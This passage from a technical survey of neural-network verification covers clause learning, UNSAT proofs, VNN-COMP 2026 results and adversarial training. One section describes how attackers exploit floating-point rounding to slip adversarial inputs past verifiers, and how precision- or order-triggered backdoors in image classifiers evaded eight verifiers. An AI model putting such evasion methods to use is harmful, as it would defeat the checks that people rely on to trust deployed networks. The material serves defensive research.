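
NeuralSAT came second overall and found 136 counterexamples, more than any other tool. α,β-CROWN's developers had tuned about ten settings for each set of problems, whereas Duong and colleagues tuned none. They had also made the last set themselves, leaving out every problem that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds.

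It is harder to tell how much of this performance comes from clause learning, and the best tool in the table used no clauses. On the 60 hard problems, NeuralSAT proved 20 more (53%) with restarts than without them, but both versions recorded clauses, so the experiment measures only the effect of restarts. The comparison with Marabou does not isolate the effect of clause learning either, because the two tools also compute their bounds differently and Marabou could not run on the larger networks.

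Duong and colleagues argue that clause learning should help most on large networks. In their largest network, which has 62,464 ReLUs, the learned clauses involved 16 ReLUs on average. A clause of that length rules out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations of ReLU states, or one in 65,536 of the total, so a solver needs many such clauses to reduce the search substantially.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) later extended NeuralSAT's search to exploit stable neurons, which keep the same state for every input left in a branch. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) attributes a significant improvement to this change, a parallel search and better restarts. The version that Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer present in *NeuralSAT* also supports many activation functions besides ReLU.

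### What a proof of UNSAT contains

A SAT answer comes with a counterexample, but an UNSAT answer normally comes with no evidence, and the tools that produce it are complicated. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer say that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code, and they cite several reports of tools that declared unsafe networks safe.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a version of Marabou that produces a proof as it searches. The proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each branching point represents a split, and each leaf contains a short calculation showing that no input fits the states chosen on the path to that leaf.

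The contradiction between P and Q shows what such a calculation looks like. Write p and q for the sums that enter P and Q. The network's equations include

x₁ + x₂ − p = 0 and x₁ − x₂ − q = 0

Multiplying both by −1 and adding them gives

p + q − 2x₁ = 0

In this branch p and q are at most 0 and x₁ is at least 0.5, so the left side is at most −1 and cannot equal 0. The proof for the leaf is the list of multipliers, which are −1 for these two equations and 0 for the others. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever linear constraints contradict each other, and a linear programming solver can produce it while checking the constraints.

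The tree also contains lemmas, which are bounds that the solver deduced from the ReLUs. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. No combination of linear equations can prove this, so a lemma contains a list of multipliers that proves the output bound and a rule for deriving the input bound from it.

To check a proof, a program walks through the tree, confirms that each split covers both states, and adds up the equations at every leaf. It doesn't have to search or divide, so it can be far simpler than the verifier. But *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point numbers, which leaves it open to the same kind of error that the proofs are meant to expose. Researchers have therefore also written a checker in Imandra, a language that let them prove the checker correct, but this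 checker works only for small networks.

### How large proofs grow

A counterexample is always short, but a proof of UNSAT may need a leaf for every branch of an exponentially large search. A better proof format probably won't solve this, because if every correct UNSAT answer had a short proof, NP would equal coNP (the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs). Whether the two are equal is an open question, and they may well not be.

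In Isac and colleagues' experiments on proof minimisation, proofs for collision-avoidance networks contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers on average. Of 180 queries on these networks, 57 ran out of memory at 16 GB.

Most of the lists were unnecessary, because Marabou saves every lemma as soon as it finds it, before it's clear whether any leaf will use it. Isac and colleagues trace back from each leaf to find the lemmas its calculation depends on, directly or through other lemmas, and delete the rest.

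A second step removes lemmas that a leaf uses but doesn't need. Suppose a lemma raised the lower bound of x₁ in the example from 0.5 to 0.6. The left side would then be at most −1.2 instead of −1. Both numbers are below 0, so the step can remove the lemma.

| Networks | Lists per proof, before | Lists per proof, after | Checking time, before | Checking time, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s |
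| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 3 s |
| Max-pooling and leaky ReLUs | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| MNIST digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |

The digit proofs have the fewest lists here but take by far the longest to check. Each list has one multiplier per equation, and the digit network, with its 1,750 ReLUs, has many more equations than the others. Minimisation lengthened verification by up to 24%. When Isac and colleagues used only the tracing step, none of the 180 collision-avoidance queries ran out of memory, and the number of UNSAT answers rose from 82 to 107.

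Elboher and colleagues propose a different way to shorten proofs. The verifier would merge similar neurons into a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. One proof would show that the smaller network has the property, and another would show that the merging was sound. They have not yet tested how much this shortens proofs.

### PICID: clauses from proofs

The list of multipliers at a leaf also shows which choices caused the contradiction. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) use this in *PICID* to obtain clauses with little extra computation. PICID connects Marabou to CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver. Whenever Marabou finds a contradiction, PICID goes through the bounds used in the calculation and traces where each one came from.

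In the example, the calculation used three bounds. The upper bounds on p and q came from splits, and the lower bound on x₁ came from the query. The clause therefore needs to mention only P and Q, and it leaves out R and S because the calculation didn't use them. If a bound came from a lemma, PICID traces that lemma's proof back until it reaches splits or the query. Some earlier tools had to solve a linear program repeatedly to find which choices they could drop.

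Every clause also comes with its own proof, so using it does not leave a gap in the final proof. PICID writes this proof in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An independent program called Carcara can check it with exact arithmetic.

The next table gives average times in seconds for UNSAT queries that every tool in the comparison solved.

| Networks | ReLUs | Marabou, own proof format | Marabou, Alethe proofs | PICID | PICID on 16 cores |
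|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 366 | 522 | 226 | 128 |
| Safety certificates | 64–198 | 104 | 174 | 64 | 30 |
| Text classifiers | 128 | 60 | 94 | 19 | 9 |
| MNIST digits | 512–1,024 | 290 | 343 | 75 | 50 |

Isac and colleagues report that PICID is 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou on UNSAT queries, or 4 to 10.2 times with 16 cores. In these comparisons, Marabou writes Alethe proofs, which slows it down. When Marabou uses its own proof format, PICID without parallel processing is about 1.6 to 3.9 times as fast. Results on SAT queries were mixed, and PICID was slower on the digits. Clauses help to rule out branches, which matters little when a solver happens to enter the right branch early.

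NeuralSAT was faster still. On the collision-avoidance networks, it returned UNSAT for 135 queries, compared with 95 for PICID and 110 for PICID on 16 cores. But only 58 of those 135 answers came with a proof that passed its check, compared with 94 for PICID. NeuralSAT's proofs leave out many details, so its checker has to solve optimisation problems itself, using floating-point arithmetic. PICID doesn't use the fast bounding methods that give NeuralSAT much of its speed, because the bounds are hard to turn into detailed proofs.

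More than 99% of PICID's proofs were valid. In one exception, a query about a safety certificate, PICID returned UNSAT although Marabou had found a counterexample. The proof contained steps marked as unproved, which showed where in the search the error could have occurred. In two other queries, Carcara rejected the proof. Without proofs, all three would have looked like ordinary UNSAT answers. The proofs still do not cover the simplifications that Marabou makes before the search starts.

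### Reusing clauses at other distances

To find the exact distance at which a network first fails, a verifier has to answer a series of queries about the same input. Narrowing a range of 0.1 to 0.001 by repeated halving takes seven queries. Solvers normally start each one from scratch.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, worked out that a solver can keep its clauses for a second query when that query concerns the same network and its allowed inputs and forbidden outputs are all among those of the first. If no input in a large region makes P and Q inactive together, no input in a smaller region inside it does either.

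A solver can reuse clauses from larger distances at smaller ones, but not the reverse. If the region in the example grows so that x₁ can be as low as −0.5, it includes the input x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = 0, where both P and Q are inactive. A solver that kept the old clause would skip this input and might return UNSAT when a counterexample exists.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and tried to find the distance for 1,000 handwritten digits. Reuse cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up, and raised the number of digits solved within the time limit from 160 to 185. The gain was modest because the solver could reuse clauses only from queries that found a counterexample or ran out of time, and those that found a counterexample may have stopped before recording many clauses. Queries that returned UNSAT didn't help, because every smaller distance is then UNSAT too and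 doesn't need checking.

Reusing clauses helped more when Marabou ran out of time on an input region and cut it in half, since each half lies inside the original region. On 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92. These queries came from a loop that retrains a network on the counterexamples a verifier finds. But Elsaleh and colleagues reused clauses only within each query, as Marabou kept dividing its region, and not between rounds of retraining.

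### When the weights change

After retraining, any of the old clauses may fail to hold. Suppose retraining changes Q to ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1.2) and leaves P and the original region unchanged. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.6, both sums are now −0.1, so P and Q are both inactive. The clause "P is active or Q is active" is now false, and a solver that relied on it could miss a counterexample.

A smaller change might have left the clause intact. If retraining subtracts β from the sum that enters Q, the same multipliers as before give

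p + q − 2x₁ + β = 0

The left side is at most β − 1, so the contradiction holds as long as β is below 1. The solver must check whether the old proof still works, but this takes far less time than finding a new one.

Yang, Chi and colleagues built a tool called DeepInc on this idea (*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, 2023). They consider clause reuse unsuitable when the weights change, because retraining can alter every equation at once, so DeepInc keeps the old search tree instead. At each leaf that was UNSAT, it applies the same ReLU states to the new network, recomputes the bounds and checks whether they still lead to a contradiction. If they don't, it starts a new search from that leaf. If the old answer was SAT, it looks first in the branch that contained the counterexample, then in nearby branches that the old search never reached. This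 keeps the method sound and complete for the new weights.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepInc on five collision-avoidance networks after changing their weights at random by up to 5%. DeepInc could confirm about 86% to 89% of the old UNSAT leaves without a new search, and this share barely depended on the size of the change. It was faster than Marabou in 81% of cases and took half as long in total. Most of the benefit came from SAT queries, where the new counterexample often lay in the same branch as the old one.

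These tests provide limited evidence about retraining, because in every case the changed network gave the same answer as the original, SAT or UNSAT. Retraining on counterexamples is supposed to turn SAT into UNSAT. When it succeeds, the branch that DeepInc searches first contains no counterexample, so DeepInc must search all the branches that the old search skipped after finding its counterexample. It has no earlier proof to check for those branches.

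## The 2026 verification competition: scale and trust

The developers of Marabou, NeuralSAT and PICID chose the problems for most of the comparisons so far. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, is more neutral. In 2026, the organisers ran all the tools themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. Ladner and colleagues report that 13 tools competed that year, on a main track of 24 problem sets with 3,373 queries. The teams propose many of the problems and vote on which ones belong in the main track, so the contest is not perfectly neutral. The team behind the winner, α,β-CROWN, proposed seven of the 24 sets.

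### Rules and ranking

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, SAT or UNSAT, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets 0 if it runs out of time. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers then scale the points for each set so that the best tool gets 100, and a negative total counts as 0. The highest possible score over the 24 sets is 2,400.

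| Place | Tool | Score | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |

NeuralSAT is the only entrant whose developers describe clause learning as part of its search. All 94 of its wrong answers were in two sets, and they reduced its score on both to 0. If it had timed out on those queries instead, it would have scored about 1,866 and come third.

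Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) ranked it third and NeuralSAT last of eight. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked NeuralSAT second, and Marabou had already dropped out by then. We can't tell from these rankings how Marabou would do today.

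The winner, α,β-CROWN, now uses a technique close to clause learning. According to Brix and colleagues, it derives extra constraints from branches it has already ruled out and uses them in the rest of the search.

Vibecheck, a new entrant, took second place and gave no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

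*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN proves that a score stays above 0. The tool works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. It replaces every undecided ReLU with a straight line, which lies below the ReLU's graph where the ReLU raises the score and above it where the ReLU lowers the score. At the input, this leaves one linear function that the score never falls below. Its minimum over the input box is easy to find, since each input takes its lowest or highest value. If the minimum is above 0, the property is proved. Otherwise the tool splits the box or an undecided ReLU into two cases (branching) and computes new, usually tighter bounds for each.

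The small network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), shows why these bounds are better than interval arithmetic. At distance 0.4, x lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so ReLU(x) is simply x. The sum 2x − 1 lies between −0.8 and 0.8, and the line above its ReLU is 0.5 × (2x − 1 + 0.8), or x − 0.1. Therefore

y ≥ x − (x − 0.1) = 0.1

This is the exact minimum, found without splitting. Interval arithmetic gave only −0.7, whereas here x stays in the formula until the end and cancels out.

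The α in the tool's name refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool can adjust to improve the bound. The β refers to a way of including the chosen ReLU states in the bounds.

The method suits graphics processors because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. All branches use the same operations on different numbers, so a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of branches at once. Simplex is much harder to speed up this way because each pivot depends on the one before.

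Many queries can be solved without branching. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic tool, solved 46% of the queries by running a gradient attack and then propagating bounds, with no branching.

### How large the networks are

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 89.2% |
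| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 31.5% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% | 68.0% |
| VGG16 (larger photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |

Verifiers now solve the ACAS Xu queries much faster than Reluplex did. Reluplex spent 110 hours on its 41 proofs of rule 1. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and many took under five seconds. These included rule 7, which Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove.

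The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is more than 1,800 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, which can leave most ReLUs in a fixed state. The transformers have only two or three layers, but they multiply activations together and use other curved functions, so splitting ReLUs into active and inactive cases does not make them linear.

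VGG16, which dates from 2014, is also the largest network for which Ladner and colleagues list a size. The largest language models in use have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, over a thousand times as many as VGG16 and over a million times as many as the vision transformers in the table. None of the sets that Ladner and colleagues describe requires a proof about a complete language model.

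The sentence classifiers come closest, but only because they take their input from a language model. Sentence-BERT, a separate network, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A classifier with 128 ReLUs then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. To define the queries, the benchmark's developers changed each sentence in ways that kept its meaning and took the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. A proof covers everything in this box, but not Sentence-BERT itself or any new wording that Sentence-BERT places outside the box.

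The developers had trained these classifiers against attacks inside such boxes. Even so, 662 of the 1,080 queries turned out to have a counterexample. (A counterexample here is a list of numbers, and there may be no real sentence that produces it.)

The solved shares also depend on how the developers picked the queries. For one set, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for six image networks trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, about 5% timed out. Kaulen then chose 60 queries, deliberately including a large proportion of hard ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 63% of them in the competition. A verifier can therefore solve a low share of the competition queries but a high share of queries on ordinary test images.

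### UNSAT answers without a proof

A tool earns 10 points for an UNSAT answer, even without a proof, unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox has no proof method. It runs the network on many evenly spread inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and answers UNSAT if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but SobolBox received points for 204 of them and tied for first place on two sets.

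The results on the vision transformer set are harder to judge. A tool called ACT answered UNSAT for all 200 queries and took first place on the set, ahead of α,β-CROWN with 123. This may be a real advance, but a tool that always answered UNSAT might have done just as well, because the set's developers had removed images on which a strong gradient attack succeeded. Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets and came tenth overall.

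There is a precedent from 2024, when the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's competition version was unsound on these same transformers. Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou passed the problem to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed when there should have been a counterexample.

Two sets in 2026 test for such errors directly. SAT ReLU encodes 100 Boolean formulas with known answers as networks, much as the NP-completeness proof for Reluplex does. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that are hard to find with gradient attacks. α,β-CROWN gave its one wrong answer on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed, and NeuralSAT gave eight of its wrong answers there.

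The organisers count both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples as wrong answers. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 wrong answers, and its developer blames a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Some of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers may also be faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every UNSAT answer, like those PICID and Marabou can produce.

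### When two opposite answers both count as right

Most verifiers model a network using real numbers, but the network runs in floating point, which rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In single precision (32 bits per number), adding 1 to 2²⁴ changes nothing, so the result is 0. Double precision (64 bits) gives the correct result, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the subtraction comes first, so the order of operations matters too.

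A counterexample close to a boundary may therefore work in the verifier and fail when the organisers run the network. Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, but this changes the property being checked. Suppose x in the small network may range from 0.00005 to 0.99995. The lowest possible score is 0.00005, so no input has a score of 0 or less and UNSAT is correct. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 0, where the score is exactly 0. One tool could then prove the property while another "refuted" it, and both answers could count as correct.

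In 2026, the input had to satisfy the original limits exactly. The organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software and compared the output with the property. There were three possible outcomes:

- If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct. It also proved that any UNSAT answer to the same query was wrong.
- If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the organisers put the counterexample in a separate category. Ladner and colleagues write that it received full points, but the organisers could not use it to penalise UNSAT answers.
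- Otherwise, the counterexample was invalid.

In the example, x = 0 is now invalid because it is outside the range. The input x = 0.00005 is allowed, and its score of 0.00005 puts it in the separate category. Opposite answers can therefore still both go unpenalised, but relaxing an input limit can no longer make a true property false. The organisers' reference run also uses floating point, so another version of the software might classify a borderline case differently.

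### Attacks on the gap

Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can search for such borderline cases systematically. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses Gurobi, in three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in its neighbourhood where the original class has the smallest lead.
3. Change small patches of that image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel, and keep the changes that reduce the lead until rounding errors tip the image into another class.

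This worked in 82 of 320 cases, covering 64 images and five ways of running the same networks. It succeeded most often, in 32 of 64 cases, against a fast method of computing convolutions that has larger rounding errors.

These images are borderline by design, and a less precise verifier would not have proved them robust. CROWN, the bound propagation method on which α,β-CROWN builds, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones, because its loose bounds acted as a safety margin.

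That margin disappears if the attacker can also choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that should always output 0 but could output slightly more because of rounding. The rival class had a fixed score of only 0.0000001, so the rounding error was enough to change the result. CROWN reported the network robust, yet Jia and Rinard found adversarial inputs for all five ways of running it. An attacker can make the scores look normal by multiplying them by ten million at the end.

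In 2021, Zombori and colleagues instead exploited rounding errors in the verifier's optimiser to hide a backdoor, a mechanism in the network that changes its behaviour. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, it worked against MIPVerify and two other tools, but not against the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN, a part of α,β-CROWN.

Szász and colleagues then built backdoors that respond to the computer running the network. In one, a neuron calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and the result depends on whether the computer uses single or double precision. A digit classifier with such neurons added was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other. Other backdoors respond to the order of additions, which can depend on something as minor as how many images the computer processes at once. With one of these, switching from ten images at a time to one, on the same graphics processor and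 with the same software, cut accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, and none reliably detected the precision backdoor. All eight also missed the hardest of the order backdoors, although that one did not activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried.

More careful arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this, because even an exact proof is about the real-number network, and the deployed network computes a different function. The same applies to PICID's proofs, even though Carcara checks them exactly. Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier must account for the precision, rounding and order of operations on the target computer. If these never vary, interval arithmetic that follows the same order gives correct bounds. If the order can change from run to run, the verifier has to find the worst one, which they suspect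 is NP-hard. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that the computer can round away any error.

The backdoors matter most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted source. For an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually small. The largest lead that Jia and Rinard's random changes overcame was 0.00032. A user can therefore ask the verifier to prove a lead of, say, 0.01 rather than any lead above 0, although this offers no strict guarantee. Asking for a larger lead is especially sensible after a repair, because a loop that stops at the first UNSAT answer may leave the correct class barely ahead.

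## Adversarial training measured exactly on small networks

A verifier that can prove robustness at one distance can also measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill used Reluplex to measure this distance for two copies of a small digit classifier, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. They wanted to know whether adversarial training moves the nearest adversarial examples further away or only makes them harder for current attacks to find. More attacks could not settle this, because a defence that withstands them may still fail against a new one. Carlini and two other researchers had just broken seven of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference.

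### Closing in on the nearest adversarial example

Each search concerns one image and one wrong target class, for example a 7 that the network should read as a 1. It starts from an adversarial example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose distance from the image is the first upper limit. The first lower limit is 0. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Ask Reluplex whether any input within the distance halfway between the two limits gets the target class.
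2. If the answer is SAT, lower the upper limit. If it is UNSAT, raise the lower limit to the halfway distance.
3. Stop once the limits are less than 0.001 apart.

The procedure ends with an adversarial example within the upper limit and a proof that none is closer than the lower limit. Starting from a distance of 0.042, which is typical for the normally trained network, it takes six queries.

The existing Reluplex program could measure distance only in L∞. For L1 it also had to add up absolute values, so Carlini and colleagues wrote each one as a ReLU:

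|z| = ReLU(2z) − z

For z = 0.3 this gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and for z = −0.3 it gives 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. One such term per pixel adds 784 ReLUs to the query, while the network itself has only 72. L1 distances are also larger, so the search needs more halvings. From a starting distance of 7.5, it takes 13 queries.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) avoids the extra ReLUs by giving each pixel a variable d that must be at least z and at least −z, and then minimising the sum of these variables. Minimising the sum makes each d equal |z|, so linear inequalities are enough to encode the absolute value.

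### Madry's adversarial training

For the second copy of the network, Carlini and colleagues used a method that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had published in 2017. It looks for weights θ that minimise

the average over training images x of: max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ; θ)

The inner part looks for the most damaging change δ to an image, with no pixel changing by more than ε. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the damage.

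Solving both parts exactly would be even harder than verification. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that finding weights that make a ReLU network robust around even one input is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. If a widely held conjecture is right, such problems are hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.

Madry and colleagues therefore approximate the inner part with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the allowed box and takes many small steps that increase the loss. If a step takes a pixel outside the box, PGD moves it back to the edge. The training program then updates the weights on the resulting image with its correct label, and repeats the attack on the updated network.

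The training examples came from a gradient attack, and Reluplex only measured the result, so the experiment does not show the effect of retraining a network on the solver's own counterexamples.

### The same ten digits before and after

The network has three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs each and about 20,000 weights. The normally trained copy is 97% accurate. Carlini and colleagues picked ten test digits arbitrarily and tried all nine wrong classes for each, for a total of 90 searches per network and type of distance. Many searches ran out of time, and under L∞, 35 of the 90 finished for both networks.

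| Measurement | Normal training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, exact minimum, 35 searches | 0.039 | 0.165 | 4.2 |
| L∞, Carlini–Wagner attack, same 35 | 0.042 | 0.18 | 4.3 |
| L∞, closest example found, all 90 | 0.061 | 0.203 | 3.3 |
| L1, closest example found, all 90 | 7.49 | 8.13 | 1.1 |

In the 35 finished pairs, the average minimum distance rose from about 10 grey levels (out of 255) to about 42. The paper reports this as an improvement "by" 423%, but the new average is 423% of the old one, which is an increase of 323%. Because the distances are exact, the gain also holds against attacks not yet invented.

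In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the distance shrank, by 12.8% on average. In these cases, the adversarially trained network's nearest adversarial example is closer to the image than any the normally trained network had for that class, so it is a new failure. Madry's formula allows this because it minimises an average over all training images, so a single image can end up worse off.

The factor of 4.2 depends on which searches finished. On the normally trained network, Reluplex finished 38 searches, with an average distance of 0.038. In the other 52, the closest known examples when time ran out were about 0.078 away on average, so the finished searches may well be the ones with unusually close adversarial examples. Over all 90 searches, the ratio falls to 3.3. This ratio is also inexact, because the unfinished searches may have missed closer examples on either network.

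The sample is also small. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines a network's global robustness as the average minimum distance over the whole population of inputs, which ten digits can only roughly estimate. The averages here also treat all nine target classes equally, whereas an attacker who doesn't care which mistake the network makes can choose the nearest one.

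Under L1, the closest known adversarial examples were only about 8% further away after adversarial training. Reluplex finished 6 of the 90 L1 searches on the normally trained network, so the true change is unknown, but there is no sign of a fourfold gain. Madry's training limits how much each pixel can change but not the total change, so a large gain in L∞ need not carry over to L1.

### How close the gradient attack came

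On the 35 pairs, the Carlini–Wagner attack alone would have given almost the same ratio, 4.3. Reluplex proved that the attack had not missed any much closer adversarial examples.

Adversarial training can overfit to one attack, as it did in the network that Bastani and colleagues fine-tuned. If that had happened here, the attack's adversarial examples would have moved farther from the original inputs while the true nearest ones stayed put, widening the gap between them. The exact search found examples about 12% closer than the attack's on the normally trained network and 11% closer on the adversarially trained one, so the gap did not grow. Because the training used PGD and the test used a different attack, this is evidence against overfitting to gradient attacks in general, at least on these digits.

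Individual gaps could be much larger. The nearest adversarial example was often 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found, and for one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network it was 21% to 47% closer, depending on the target class. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and converged to a worse local minimum. A small first step towards the true nearest example was enough for it to reach that example, but random first steps helped little.

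### Why the trained network was easier to check

Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 L∞ searches on the adversarially trained network and 38 on the other network. Under L1, it finished 64 and 6, respectively. This is surprising because the larger starting distances should have made the searches longer.

Carlini and colleagues tested one explanation, that adversarial training makes a network rely less on the nonlinearity of its ReLUs. For each search, they counted the ReLUs that switched between active and inactive from the original image to the adversarial example. The counts for the two networks showed no statistically significant difference, and the researchers left the cause unexplained.

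The count includes only ReLUs that switch between two inputs, but a verifier must handle every ReLU that might switch anywhere in the neighbourhood. If a ReLU is active at both inputs but inactive elsewhere in the neighbourhood, the count omits it, and Reluplex may still have to split on it.

In an adversarially trained digit network with 400 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues proved that all but 55 ReLUs, on average, kept one state across the whole neighbourhood within an L∞ distance of 0.1 of an input. They credit adversarial training, but they had also penalised large weights during training, which may have contributed.

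Sparser weights are another possible explanation. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) explain why adversarial training tends to produce them in a network without ReLUs. If each pixel changes by at most ε, an output can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Adversarial training therefore reduces this sum, which tends to leave many weights at 0 and so gives the verifier's linear programs fewer variables. Xiao and colleagues observed the same tendency in ReLU networks.

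Xiao and colleagues adversarially trained a larger network, a convolutional digit classifier with about 4,800 ReLUs. A verifier given an hour per image proved only 19 of 100 images robust at distance 0.1. The researchers then trained another copy with a penalty on large weights and set its smallest weights to 0. The verifier proved 89% of the test images robust within two minutes each, and the network's ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

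### Exact measurements on larger networks

Tjeng and colleagues replaced Reluplex with mixed-integer programming. For a ReLU with input z between l and u (l below 0, u above 0) and output y, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These inequalities force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, they would describe Planet's triangle. ReLUs that provably never switch don't need this variable. The tool, MIPVerify, found minimum distances 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex.

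For the 400-ReLU network, this speed let Tjeng and colleagues finish the search for every image in the MNIST test set at distance 0.1. The network misclassified 4.02% of the images as they were, and 9.74% either as they were or after some allowed change. PGD found failures for 9.03%, so it missed about 70 of the 10,000 images. Tjeng and colleagues give no exact figures for a normally trained copy, so these results do not show how much adversarial training helped.

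Marro and Lombardi measured both kinds of network on a much larger sample of 2,241 digits and 2,269 CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained three small architectures for each dataset and used MIPVerify to find the nearest adversarial example of any wrong class under L∞. They also ran seven attacks on each image and kept the closest adversarial example they found. The "attack gap" below is how much further away this example was than the true nearest one, on average.

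| Network | ReLUs | Solved, normal training | Solved, adversarial training | Attack gap, normal | Attack gap, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits A | 100 | 95.4% | 99.6% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Digits B | 256 | 74.6% | 85.7% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Digits C | 288 | 86.2% | 97.3% | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| Photographs A | 1,800 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Photographs B | 980 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
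| Photographs C | 464 | 100% | 100% | 2.1% | 3.1% |

The adversarially trained network was easier to solve in five of the six pairs, as in the 2017 experiment, though the difference was small for the photographs. The attack gap grew in all six pairs, so attacks seem to overstate the robustness of adversarially trained networks slightly more than that of normally trained ones, but an error of at most 9% could not explain a fourfold gain. Marro and Lombardi, who were mainly testing attacks, plot the exact distances but give no average gain from adversarial training.

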